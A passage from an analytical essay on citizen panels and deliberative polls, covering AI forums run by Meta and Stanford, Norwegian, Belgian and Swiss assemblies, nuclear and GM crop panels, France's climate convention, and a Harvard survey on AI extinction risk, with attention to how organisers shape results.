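As in 2023, people therefore learned what terms meant more readily than how the systems worked. A briefing can define a term in one sentence, but explaining how training changes a model takes longer. Before the event, the lab also offered participants a chatbot that answered questions from the briefing, and 56.5% used it. The rest may have read the briefing itself, but the figure fits the earlier argument that paying people to attend does not guarantee they will study.

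Many of the opinion changes came from people who had no opinion at first. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to capture rose by 18 points, from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support fell by only about two points, while the share in the middle fell by about six and the share who answered "don't know" or gave no answer fell by about nine. More people seem to have changed sides on rules for using the glasses in public, where support for having no rules fell from 35.8% to 24.3%.

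The lab's report also covers ten national samples that deliberated between 2023 and 2025. In all ten, more people said after the event than before it that AI had a positive impact on their lives. The increase ranged from about one point in South Africa to almost 12 in Turkey. An increase in all ten is unlikely to be luck, but these figures include no controls, and Meta sponsored the events.

In the United States, opinion of AI changed more between the two forums than during them. Just under 50% of American participants began the 2023 forum with a positive view of AI's impact, compared with 38% in November 2025. The later forum raised the share to 47%, still below where the earlier group had started. The two groups were different people, but a company relying on the 2023 results in 2025 might have been badly out of date.

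### AI agents and Colorado's AI law

Also in November 2025, the lab ran what it called the first Industry-Wide Forum, with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. At the forum, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. They were more open to those uses if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before it finished a task. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about it rather than guessing from their language or location.

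These preferences are useful to a company designing an agent, but Meta's summary gives no figures for how much opinions changed or what people learned. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, associate director Alice Siu announced a second forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions.

A month before the forum on agents, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI legislation. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in the Colorado AI Act. The law covers algorithms that make or inform decisions about people in areas such as hiring, health care and housing, and does not deal with generative AI. Participants discussed consumers' rights and the separate legal duties of companies that build these systems and companies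 that use them.

The control groups were larger than the groups that deliberated, which helps to separate the effect of deliberation from other changes. But 52 people are too few to measure opinion in Colorado precisely. A true random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points if half of it supported a proposal, compared with seven for the national sample. In May 2026, after the deliberation, Colorado's legislature passed a bill repealing significant parts of the law, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

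### A controlled test in Norway

In June and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, researchers held two days of deliberation in Norway on whether public bodies should use AI to decide where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and whom to release on parole. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* that participants became more supportive overall. The table shows average support on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly).

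| Use of AI | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Granting parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Participants' support rose by nearly a point on each question, while the controls barely changed. On parole, the average participant went from mild opposition to mild support. The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), reports effects of between 0.85 and 1.0 points. Because the study included so few people, the true effects could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6 points.

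Arnesen and colleagues link the increase to what participants had learned about each use, but they had people rate their own knowledge instead of testing it. Participants rated their knowledge of AI higher after the event, while the controls' ratings stayed about the same. Self-ratings are unreliable, so the higher ratings may reflect confidence more than learning. Participants also read a briefing, talked to one another and heard from experts, and any of these could have changed their minds. A person might trust an algorithm just because the expert who explained it seemed sensible.

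The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population, but only 207 took part, including the controls, which is fewer than 1%. The researchers used official records to compare participants with those who did not take part. The two groups were similar in sex, income and place of birth, but 61% of participants had a degree, compared with 36% of the others, and 81% had voted in the last national election, compared with 69%. Reweighting the results by age, sex and county made almost no difference, but it did not correct for education.

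### Citizens' assemblies in Belgium and Switzerland

Citizens' assemblies take more time than deliberative polls, which gives busy or uninterested people more reason to stay away. Organisers partly compensate by choosing a balanced group from the volunteers. For its 2024 citizens' panel on AI, the Belgian government sent 16,200 letters to randomly selected addresses. Half went to people in less favourable socio-economic circumstances, because they volunteer less often. The government received 1,170 positive replies and chose 60 people to meet targets for region, age, sex and other traits, deliberately over-representing young people. Members met for three weekends. They each received €320 and had access to free childcare, and only three dropped out.

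Members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 out of 5 before the panel to 3.8 afterwards, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). Their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Their agreement that it threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although their final text warned of job losses and rising unemployment. They may have thought governments could manage the disruption, or the survey question may have been too vague to capture their view.

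The report attributes these changes to the panel, but without a control group it cannot rule out other causes, and there was a lot of AI news in the two months between the first and last weekends. The questionnaire also did not test what members knew. The organisers deliberately left technical descriptions of how AI works out of the discussions because they regarded members' expertise as "social and human, not technological". Some members felt they lacked information. One said the panel did not yet know enough about AI's economic effects to give them a separate section in its report.

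The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland took place over four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people whom the Federal Statistical Office had selected at random. A total of 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 of them were willing and able to attend, and 40 took part. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how each stage changed the group.

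| Group | University-level education | On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 734 people who answered the questionnaire | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| 177 people willing and able to attend | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| 40 members | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Graduates were more likely to volunteer, and people on the political right were less likely to. The organisers gave under-represented groups a better chance in the final draw. This left graduates under-represented, and people on the right still were too, though less than among the volunteers. The organisers could not adjust for everything. Most members voted regularly, so the assembly had few of the people who normally ignore politics. Public choice theorists worry most about the ignorance of this group. Only about a tenth of the people who received the letter replied, 734 in all. The organisers suspect that some people did not reply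 because they felt they knew too little about AI.

The members wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term funding for research, help for workers who must change careers, and labels for work made by humans. The proposals show what a varied group could agree on after four days. The survey of 734 people took place before the assembly, so it does not measure whether members' views changed or what they learned.

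### Consumer questions and catastrophic risk

Most of these panels discussed products or public services that people could easily imagine using. Participants in Meta's forums decided whether chatbots should remember their conversations and when glasses should record, and the Norwegians considered three specific government decisions. The Belgian and Swiss assemblies had a wider scope. The Belgians wanted humans to keep ultimate responsibility for decisions in war, and the Swiss wanted to limit how much AI systems can decide on their own. But none of these panels was mainly asked to decide how dangerous a model must be before its developer should withhold it, or whether companies should pause development.

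In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63% of respondents said they were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. *Citizens and Experts Unite* reports that a separate consultation for France's 2025 AI Action Summit found strong support for "clear thresholds for oversight", but deciding where to set such thresholds is much harder than supporting them.

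A panel on the release of a model like GPT-6 Astra would also have to work with less certain facts. Norwegian officials could describe how they currently decide where refugees will live and what an algorithm would change, but no one can describe an AI catastrophe from experience, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. People in Norway grew more comfortable with AI after looking closely at particular uses, but looking closely at a model that might break into well-defended computer systems could just as easily make panelists more afraid.

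## Citizen panels on nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate policy

Panels on AI are too recent for anyone to know how well their judgements will last, but the record for older technologies is longer. Between 2003 and 2020, governments in Britain, South Australia, South Korea and France asked ordinary people about genetically modified crops, nuclear waste, nuclear reactors and carbon emissions.

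### South Korea's unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to halt two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6 (also spelled Shin-Kori). Construction was 29.5% complete and had already cost 1.6 trillion won, or about $1.4 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The government set up a committee to find out what citizens would decide after studying the question, instead of cancelling the reactors outright. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reported that the builder stopped work for three months and expected the pause to cost about 100 billion won.

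The committee surveyed 20,006 people by phone and invited 500, chosen at random to reflect the country's demographics. On 16 September, 478 came to an orientation, and 471 stayed to the end. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, they received a 70-page sourcebook in which the committee wrote the chapters on the procedure and on nuclear science and history, and each side wrote a chapter making its own case. Participants also heard lectures from competing experts, questioned them and talked in small groups, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). The month of study ended with a three-day session in October.

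In the phone survey, 36.6% wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to cancel them and 35.8% were undecided. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reports that in the final vote, 59.5% chose to finish and 40.5% to cancel. Both sides gained, so much of the change probably came from undecided people making up their minds. If nobody switched sides, nearly two thirds of the undecided chose to finish. According to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*, the committee gave a margin of error of 3.6 points and said that a stable power supply was a prime reason for the choice. The vote did not measure how well participants understood reactor safety or the electricity grid.

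A small majority, 53.2%, also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. This is consistent with finishing two reactors already under construction. However, it is weaker evidence of considered opinion, because the deliberation had concentrated on the two reactors and the closing presentation by the side that wanted to cancel them may have swayed some answers.

Moon accepted the result and asked supporters of the election pledge to do the same, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. The reactors were due to start up in March 2021 and March 2022 but were still under construction in 2024. The delay weakens the case for finishing them but does not show that cancelling would have been better, since the country would then have needed other power stations.

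### South Australia's nuclear waste jury

South Australia considered storing other countries' nuclear waste for a fee. In May 2016, a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) predicted that a storage site could earn 100 billion Australian dollars over 120 years, according to Green Career's *Jury votes down nuclear dump*. That is about $830 million a year, or roughly $490 a year for each of the state's 1.7 million people.

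The state government then asked a citizens' jury of about 350 people under what circumstances, if any, the state could take the waste. The jurors met for six days over three weekends and heard more than 100 witnesses, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. Two thirds of them rejected the plan "under any circumstances". According to The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016), their 50-page report raised concerns about economics, safety, trust and the lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people.

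The jurors wrote that the income forecasts rested on "assumptions with little support", according to SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal*. This criticism was reasonable because there was no established market in the permanent disposal of other countries' spent fuel, so nobody could check the forecasts against a price that a customer had paid. Six days of hearings were enough for people without training in economics to find a weak point in an expert report, although they had no better forecast to offer.

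The premier, Jay Weatherill, said the debate was not over, and the government raised the idea of a referendum. A Greens member quoted in linksunten's *Is South Australia’s nuclear dumping plan dead?*, an article on an activist site, said the government lacked the upper house votes to hold one. The government gave up the plan in 2017. Because the store was never built, nobody can know whether it would have been safe or profitable.

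### Why the two nuclear panels disagreed

Both groups studied nuclear technology for a few weeks and reached opposite verdicts, but they were deciding very different things.

| | South Korea, 2017 | South Australia, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Finish or cancel two reactors | Whether any conditions would justify taking foreign waste |
| Cost of saying no | Writing off 1.6 trillion won of work and finding other power | Giving up a forecast income |
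| What the government had wanted | To cancel | To explore the plan |
| Local experience | Decades of nuclear power | No nuclear power stations |
| Evidence | A sourcebook partly written by each side, and competing experts | A favourable royal commission report, then more than 100 witnesses |
| Form of the answer | Individual survey responses | A written report with a majority view |
| Verdict | 59.5% for finishing | Two thirds against |

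The questions alone could explain much of the difference, because a Korean who disliked nuclear power could sensibly vote to finish a reactor, and an Australian who liked it could sensibly vote no. Money already spent is not in itself a reason to finish a reactor, but completing a partly built one costs less than building a new one, and the Koreans would have had to replace the electricity. The South Australians could refuse without losing anything they already had.

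Trust probably mattered too. The Australian jurors doubted that their government could build, run and regulate the site, and it had no track record to reassure them. South Korea had an experienced operator and regulator, but Koreans also had reasons for distrust. In 2012 and 2013, it emerged that Korean suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

The effect of the evidence is the hardest to isolate because each group heard different witnesses on a different subject. An organiser could isolate it by running several panels on one proposal and changing only the briefing, or only the sponsor, but neither government did this.

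Both panels rejected changes proposed by their own governments. This is evidence against the idea that a sponsor can always get the answer it wants. It does not show that either panel was right, because people who distrusted the proposal or simply preferred to leave things as they were would have voted the same way.

### Open meetings and selected groups in Britain

In 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate called *GM Nation?* before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The government wanted to know the public's views, "particularly at the grass roots level", according to the official aims quoted in *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004). Six regional events led to between 400 and 700 local meetings, according to The Open University. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a feedback form.

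People returned 36,557 forms. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, by the campaign group GMWatch, which opposes the crops, reports that 54% of respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in the United Kingdom and only 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances. The debate's official evaluators commissioned a separate opinion survey that summer. It found 36% of people against GM food, 13% in favour and about two in five neither for nor against, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

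The form and the survey used different questions, but self-selection could produce such a gap. If 36% of the population were opposed and 54% of the forms came from opponents, then an opponent was about twice as likely as anyone else to send one in. The true ratio was probably higher, because some people who oppose a crop would not say they never want it grown. Collecting more forms in the same way would not have corrected this bias.

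The organisers also recruited ten small groups, 77 people in all, from outside the open meetings to find out whether a "silent majority" thought differently. These groups met twice, with two weeks in between to look into the subject. They started out less hostile than the people at the open meetings. By the second meeting they were more worried about the risks, although they also saw more merit in possible benefits for medicine and poor countries. The open meetings therefore exaggerated how strongly most people felt, but studying the subject moved the recruited groups some way towards the same conclusion. This evidence is only suggestive, because few people took part and there was no control group. In Norway, by contrast, people grew more supportive of AI in public services as they learned about it, so learning about a technology does not reliably make people either friendlier to it or more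 afraid of it.

Neither the forms nor the survey tested what people knew. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement* (Rowe, 2005) draws on the evaluation of GM Nation? and notes that rigorous evaluation of such exercises is difficult and rare.

Later evidence supported some of the public's fears but not others. In the survey, 85% of people thought too little was known about the long-term health effects of GM food. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no evidence that the GM foods on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones, but it also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers. Large British field trials, published soon after the debate, found that the way farmers managed GM beet and oilseed rape was worse for wildlife than conventional methods, while the way they managed GM maize was better.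 In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions, but its owner, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks.

### France's climate convention

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate asked its members to write measures that would cut France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues observed the proceedings as accredited researchers and reported on them in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022). The organisers started with 300,000 random phone numbers, reached 11,400 people and picked 190 volunteers to fill their quotas. Of the 178 they summoned, 104 attended every session. The members' political views were close to the public's, but the members cared more about the environment because the organisers had not selected for attitudes to climate change.

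Members met for seven three-day sessions, or about 21 days, more than three times as long as the Australian jurors had. A team of 19 technical advisers and six legal advisers helped them turn ideas into draft law. The researchers surveyed members' values and opinions but did not test their knowledge, so the work members produced is the best evidence of how well they handled the task.

The convention's greatest technical weakness was that members never found out whether their plan would achieve the 40% cut they had been asked for. The advisers rated the likely effect of each group of measures on a scale from low to high, and shared the ratings only days before the final vote. Nobody estimated the combined effect of the 149 measures that members approved. More intelligent or diligent members could not have worked this out without a model of the French economy and somebody to run it.

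The votes are also hard to interpret. Members passed 43 of the 44 blocks of measures they voted on, nearly all with at least 85% support, although each member had worked on only about a fifth of the proposals. Giraudet and colleagues think that voting by block raised approval, since members could reject a measure only by rejecting everything grouped with it. Members also trusted one another's work, rating their confidence in the other groups at 7.8 out of 10. But they rejected a 28-hour working week, which many of them thought unrealistic, and gave only 60% support to a lower motorway speed limit.

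The carbon tax debate shows how distrust of a government can settle a technical question. Many economists consider such a tax the cheapest way to cut emissions, but a planned increase had helped to set off the Yellow Vest protests a year before the convention. At the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the tax. At the second, a few members interrupted a discussion among economists and objected that they were not there to make up for the government's failures on the tax. The convention never returned to the subject, and by the final session 57% of those voting favoured waiting five years before even discussing an increase. Members may have judged fairly what the public would tolerate, but a few angry people ended the discussion before the others had heard it out.

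Counts of how many proposals survived vary by source and date. President Macron first accepted 146 of the 149, vetoing the motorway speed limit, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. According to DW, the climate bill that reached parliament in early 2021 contained fewer than half of the proposals. *An Analysis of the Climate Bill* (Foulon and Delage, 2021), written for the climate consultancy Carbone 4, compared the convention's text with what the government had put forward. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) examined what had happened several years later.

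| Count | As the citizens wrote it | Changed or partial | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foulon and Delage, 2021 | 12% (18 proposals) | 70% (105) | 17% (26) |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Most of the disagreement is about how to judge the proposals counted as "partial" adoptions. The citizens wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The bill set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only five routes, all of them unprofitable for Air France according to Foulon and Delage. Counting this as a partial adoption treats it as some kind of success. Averchenkova and colleagues nevertheless think the convention had more influence than most people assume, partly because it proposed measures that had not been part of the established political debate. They found that the government preferred incentives to regulation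 and responded better to detailed proposals.

When the members reconvened in February 2021, they gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 ballots were zeros, apparently from people who gave zeros whatever the government had done, but without them the average would still be only about 4.2. The government estimated that its bill would deliver between half and two thirds of the required cut in emissions, and its independent climate advisers suspected it would deliver less. Those estimates apply to the weakened bill, so the citizens' own plan has never been properly tested.

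### How much members of mini-publics learn

Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs combined 100 quantitative studies of democratic innovations, published between 1980 and 2020, and found that taking part in a mini-public increased people's knowledge, improved their reasoning and changed their policy opinions. The gain in knowledge varies widely. In Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, average scores rose by four points in Brazil and 11 in Germany.

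Conversation on its own seems to teach people little. Amsalem and Nir (2019) combined 134 studies of everyday political discussion, covering more than 400,000 people. The correlation between how often people discuss politics and how much they know about it was 0.15, which means that discussion is associated with about 2% of the variation in knowledge. Even that may overstate the effect, since people who already know a lot may talk about politics more. If a weekend on a panel teaches people more than this, much of the gain probably comes from the briefings and the experts.

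*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compared 22 mini-publics and found that reasoning improved significantly where organisers combined early group-building exercises with a long process. Luskin and Fishkin's *Deliberation and Learning* summarises earlier analyses of deliberative polls, which suggest that the participants who ended up knowing the most often accounted for a disproportionate share of the change in opinion. This is encouraging because it suggests that information changed people's minds, although those who learned most may also have been the most open to persuasion.

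A change of opinion is not necessarily an improvement. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* reports that 72% of 58 measures of opinion changed significantly across nine national deliberative polls. In one of these polls, held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, participants learned a good deal and came to favour a republic with an indirectly chosen president. Voters then rejected that option, and no fact could show which group had been right.

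### Groups scored against a known answer

Psychologists have tested groups on problems that do have a right answer. In one puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose E and 4. In a group, one person who sees the answer can prove it to the rest. Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, found that 9% of students working alone solved a puzzle of this kind, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

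Discussion also helps with estimates. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires to estimate figures such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Condorcet's theorem assumes that people judge independently. Discussion made these judgments less independent, but it let the groups discard bad guesses before averaging.

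Groups make much worse decisions when each member holds different evidence, because people tend to discuss what they all already know. In a hidden-profile experiment, a committee might choose among three job candidates. The facts that everyone has received favour the wrong candidate, and the committee can identify the best one only by pooling facts that individual members hold alone. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that such groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had all the facts.

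These experiments use short problems with verifiable answers. Whether two reactors are worth finishing is a much longer problem, and it mixes facts with preferences. The experiments do suggest that, to handle technical questions well, a panel needs experts who can demonstrate their claims as well as assert them, and shared access to the relevant facts.

### What makes frontier AI harder

Frontier AI makes both conditions difficult to meet, and it leaves less time. The Korean committee took three months and the French convention nine. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. A panel like Korea's that started on the day of the announcement would still have been recruiting members when the model was released. The Koreans were also judging a reactor design that would not change while they studied it, whereas an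 AI developer might replace a model before a panel finished its report. Panels could avoid some of these problems by setting general conditions for release in advance, but then they would be judging dangers that nobody had yet measured.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than speed. The South Australian jurors could challenge the income forecast because the royal commission had published it. A company deciding whether to release a model holds the most important test results, and it may have good reasons to withhold some of them, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems would help criminals do the same. The panel would then resemble a hidden-profile experiment in which the one person with the decisive facts is not on the committee. The company could show members the results in confidence, but the public could not check what they had seen.

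Experts on the older technologies also disagreed, but usually less widely. Members of the French climate panel first heard from a co-chair of a working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarises climate research, and many said the presentation had radically changed how they saw the problem. There is no comparably settled account of catastrophic risk from AI. AI experts and superforecasters gave median estimates of extinction risk that differed about eightfold. A panel that heard from both groups could learn why they disagree, but it would have no record of past AI catastrophes to test the estimates against, while a panel on reactors has Chernobyl and Fukushima.

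## Who chooses the questions, the experts and the evidence

A panel can weigh only the facts and arguments that reach it, and someone else usually decides which ones do. In 2010, Somin gave this as one of three reasons for doubting that structured deliberation can overcome political ignorance. The others were that panels can cover very few of the issues a government handles, and that people with good information will still reason about it in a biased way. Somin still thought structured deliberation could be useful on particular issues.

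### Somin's case against structured deliberation

Somin was writing about other scholars' ambitious plans for public deliberation. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman wanted a "deliberation day" in every election year, when all citizens could hear from the parties and discuss the main issues. Ethan Leib, another legal scholar, wanted 525 randomly selected voters to enact laws, meeting in groups of 15. But the executive branch of the US government alone had 15 cabinet departments and 56 independent agencies and government corporations when Somin wrote. To understand all of their work, citizens would have to deliberate full-time, and even that might not be enough, since experts who spend a career on one subject may know little about others.

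Nobody has to follow everything, though, if different panels take different questions. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted 733 deliberative panels by 2023. Such panels would not make the average voter much better informed, as deliberation day was meant to do, but they could give a company or a legislature informed advice on one decision, such as when to release a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Someone still has to choose which questions get a panel, and a company could hold a forum every year on how chatbots should talk without ever holding one on model releases.

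Somin also argued that deliberation could make rational irrationality worse. Panel members must spend their time discussing politics, but one member's vote hardly affects the result, so they have little reason not to dwell on the arguments they enjoy. In one experiment Somin cites, conservatives who saw evidence that US forces had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had been there. Such reactions now look rare. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found almost none. Somin's point about influence also applies less to panel members than to voters, because a panel member's chance of changing the outcome is thousands of times larger, even if the sponsor usually ignores the panel.

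The most direct evidence against Somin comes from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of about 500 US voters. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of 26 sharply partisan proposals, and the change was statistically significant on 19 (Colorado Politics, 2026). One proposal would have given every newborn a government bond that grew in value until the child turned 18. Support among Democrats fell from 62% to 21% after they discussed its cost.

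Somin notes that the people who changed their minds in earlier deliberative polls were usually those less committed to their views. This is less of a limitation for polls about AI, where many people have no settled opinion. But these people may also be easier to steer, which makes the organiser's choices more important.

### How an organiser can steer a panel

Somin uses health care to illustrate these choices. Somebody has to decide whether a panel hears from doctors, nurses, insurers or economists, and whether it considers a single public insurer, a market system or a hybrid like Singapore's. Somin expected politicians to set the rules to suit their own parties and allies. In frontier AI, the company whose products a panel is discussing is often the panel's sponsor.

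The wording of a question can rule out an answer before discussion begins. Pop Stefanija and Heyman openly describe how this happened in a citizens' jury they ran in Brussels. The jurors considered a hypothetical AI system that would decide which homes got electricity during a shortage. The researchers, whose project was about AI, told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this at all. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". The jury finished with seven principles for the system, such as collecting as little data as possible and taking users' objections into account. Anyone who read only that list might think the jurors had approved the system, when the organisers had steered them away from rejecting it.

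For its 2023 forum, Meta chose four countries where it had many users. The proposals addressed 12 questions about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should seem human. None covered how Meta should test a chatbot or when it should release one. A forum on chatbot behaviour can reasonably leave those questions out, but Meta could not then fairly cite the forum as evidence of public support for its release decisions.

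An organiser can also decide the result by leaving out an option, even if every member answers honestly. Suppose a panel of 150 is considering three ways to handle a powerful new model.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Release to everyone | Release to vetted organisations | Delay |
| 50 | Release to vetted organisations | Delay | Release to everyone |
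| 50 | Delay | Release to everyone | Release to vetted organisations |

The people in the bottom row dislike giving a few organisations an advantage over everyone else. If the organiser leaves out delay, release to everyone beats release to vetted organisations by 100 votes to 50. If the organiser leaves out release to everyone, release to vetted organisations beats delay by 100 to 50. If the organiser leaves out release to vetted organisations, delay beats release to everyone by 100 to 50. Real preferences will rarely be this evenly balanced. Deliberative polls make such conflicts easier to see because participants rate each proposal separately, but they can only rate the proposals on the list.

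OpenAI's choice of prompts and responses limited what it could learn from its 2025 survey. It designed three of the four responses to each prompt to cover a range of realistic opinions, but a participant who disliked all four could only rank them. Participants could also write their own criteria for a good response, but OpenAI said in a follow-up post that it did not show these to other participants, so it could not learn how many people shared them. Because the prompts covered principles already in the Model Spec, the survey was better at finding rules that people wanted to change than rules that were missing. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

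The choice of experts limits what members can find out. The Brussels jury heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar. People from local energy-sharing groups could also have spoken, but they were left out, partly for logistical reasons and partly because of the researchers' own assumptions about who counted as an expert. At Meta's forum, the advisory committee that checked the briefing also supplied many of the experts, so the experts might well have missed any argument the committee had overlooked.

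Whoever writes the report then decides what most readers will notice. The report by Chang and colleagues opens with four main findings: the participants were representative, more of them saw AI positively afterwards, chatbot users and non-users had similar views, and participants rated the event highly. Much further in, it says that participants objected to chatbots using their past conversations without telling them. The report includes the full results, but a busy executive or journalist may stop at the first page.

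### What the safeguards can catch

An oversight committee can remove errors and slanted wording from a briefing before members read it. The committee works best if it includes critics of the sponsor who can add questions as well as correct the text. If it starts work after the sponsor has fixed the question, it can only make the briefing on that question fairer. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, a paper on research into Ireland's citizens' assemblies, argues that an assessment should also cover what happens before members first meet and after they go home.

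Experts who disagree have good reason to expose each other's mistakes, but less reason to question an assumption they share. For example, an executive who wants to release a model next month and a safety researcher who wants another month of tests may both assume that the company should have built it. Giving two speakers equal time can also suggest that experts are evenly divided when they are not. Experts do disagree about catastrophic AI risk, but they hold more than two positions, and the organiser still has to decide which positions to include.

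If organisers publish the briefing and recordings, outsiders can look for errors and omissions, which is more useful if they see the briefing before the panel meets. But publication would not have revealed the spoken instruction to the Brussels facilitators, which the public knows about because the researchers chose to report it.

Several panels on the same question can show whether one group reached an unusual result by chance. At Meta's forum, participants in several countries raised similar objections to the secret use of past conversations, which makes a fluke less likely. But all four national panels worked from the same agenda, so their agreement doesn't rule out a slanted agenda. Organisers could test for slant by having rival groups write different briefings and randomly assigning participants to one of them. With 200 people in each of two panels, the difference in support for a proposal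 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test would detect a strong slant but could easily miss a mild one.

### A Harvard audience hears about extinction

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that AI far more capable than humans would probably wipe out humanity. On 11 March 2026, Soares presented this argument in a talk of about 13 minutes to about 180 people at Harvard University. The talk drew on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. People could answer the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

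In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of the 89 people whose before and after surveys they could match. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

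| Familiarity with the topic beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The only person who had heard nothing about the topic also gave a higher estimate afterwards. Only two experts changed their answers, too few to show that experts in general would have lowered theirs. People also became more confident, especially those who had known only a little.

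Kestin and Soares regard the rise in confidence as further evidence that people had changed their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can make an audience both more worried and more confident without teaching it anything true, and the survey did not test what people knew. The study also had no control group. News is unlikely to have changed many minds during a single evening, but some people may have given the answer they thought was expected, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If those who disliked the argument were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the results overstate how much the audience's views changed. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. A moderator raised counterarguments, but nobody on stage was there to defend the opposite view.

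Newcomers may have moved furthest because they had the most to learn, or because they knew too few counterarguments to resist. The table fits both explanations. The groups started with similar estimates, but afterwards those who knew the topic well tended to give lower ones than the newcomers did. This suggests the newcomers were not only catching up with the better-informed people in the room, since that should have brought their estimates closer together.

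Some newcomers may still have learned a great deal, since people ought to take a good argument seriously when they first hear it. To find out, researchers could randomly assign newcomers to hear only Soares, only a sceptic, or both. If each speaker moved the audience about equally far in opposite directions, the change would depend mainly on whom the organiser had invited. Researchers could also test whether newcomers could explain the best arguments on each side, and ask for their estimates again a month later.

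### When discussion makes groups more extreme

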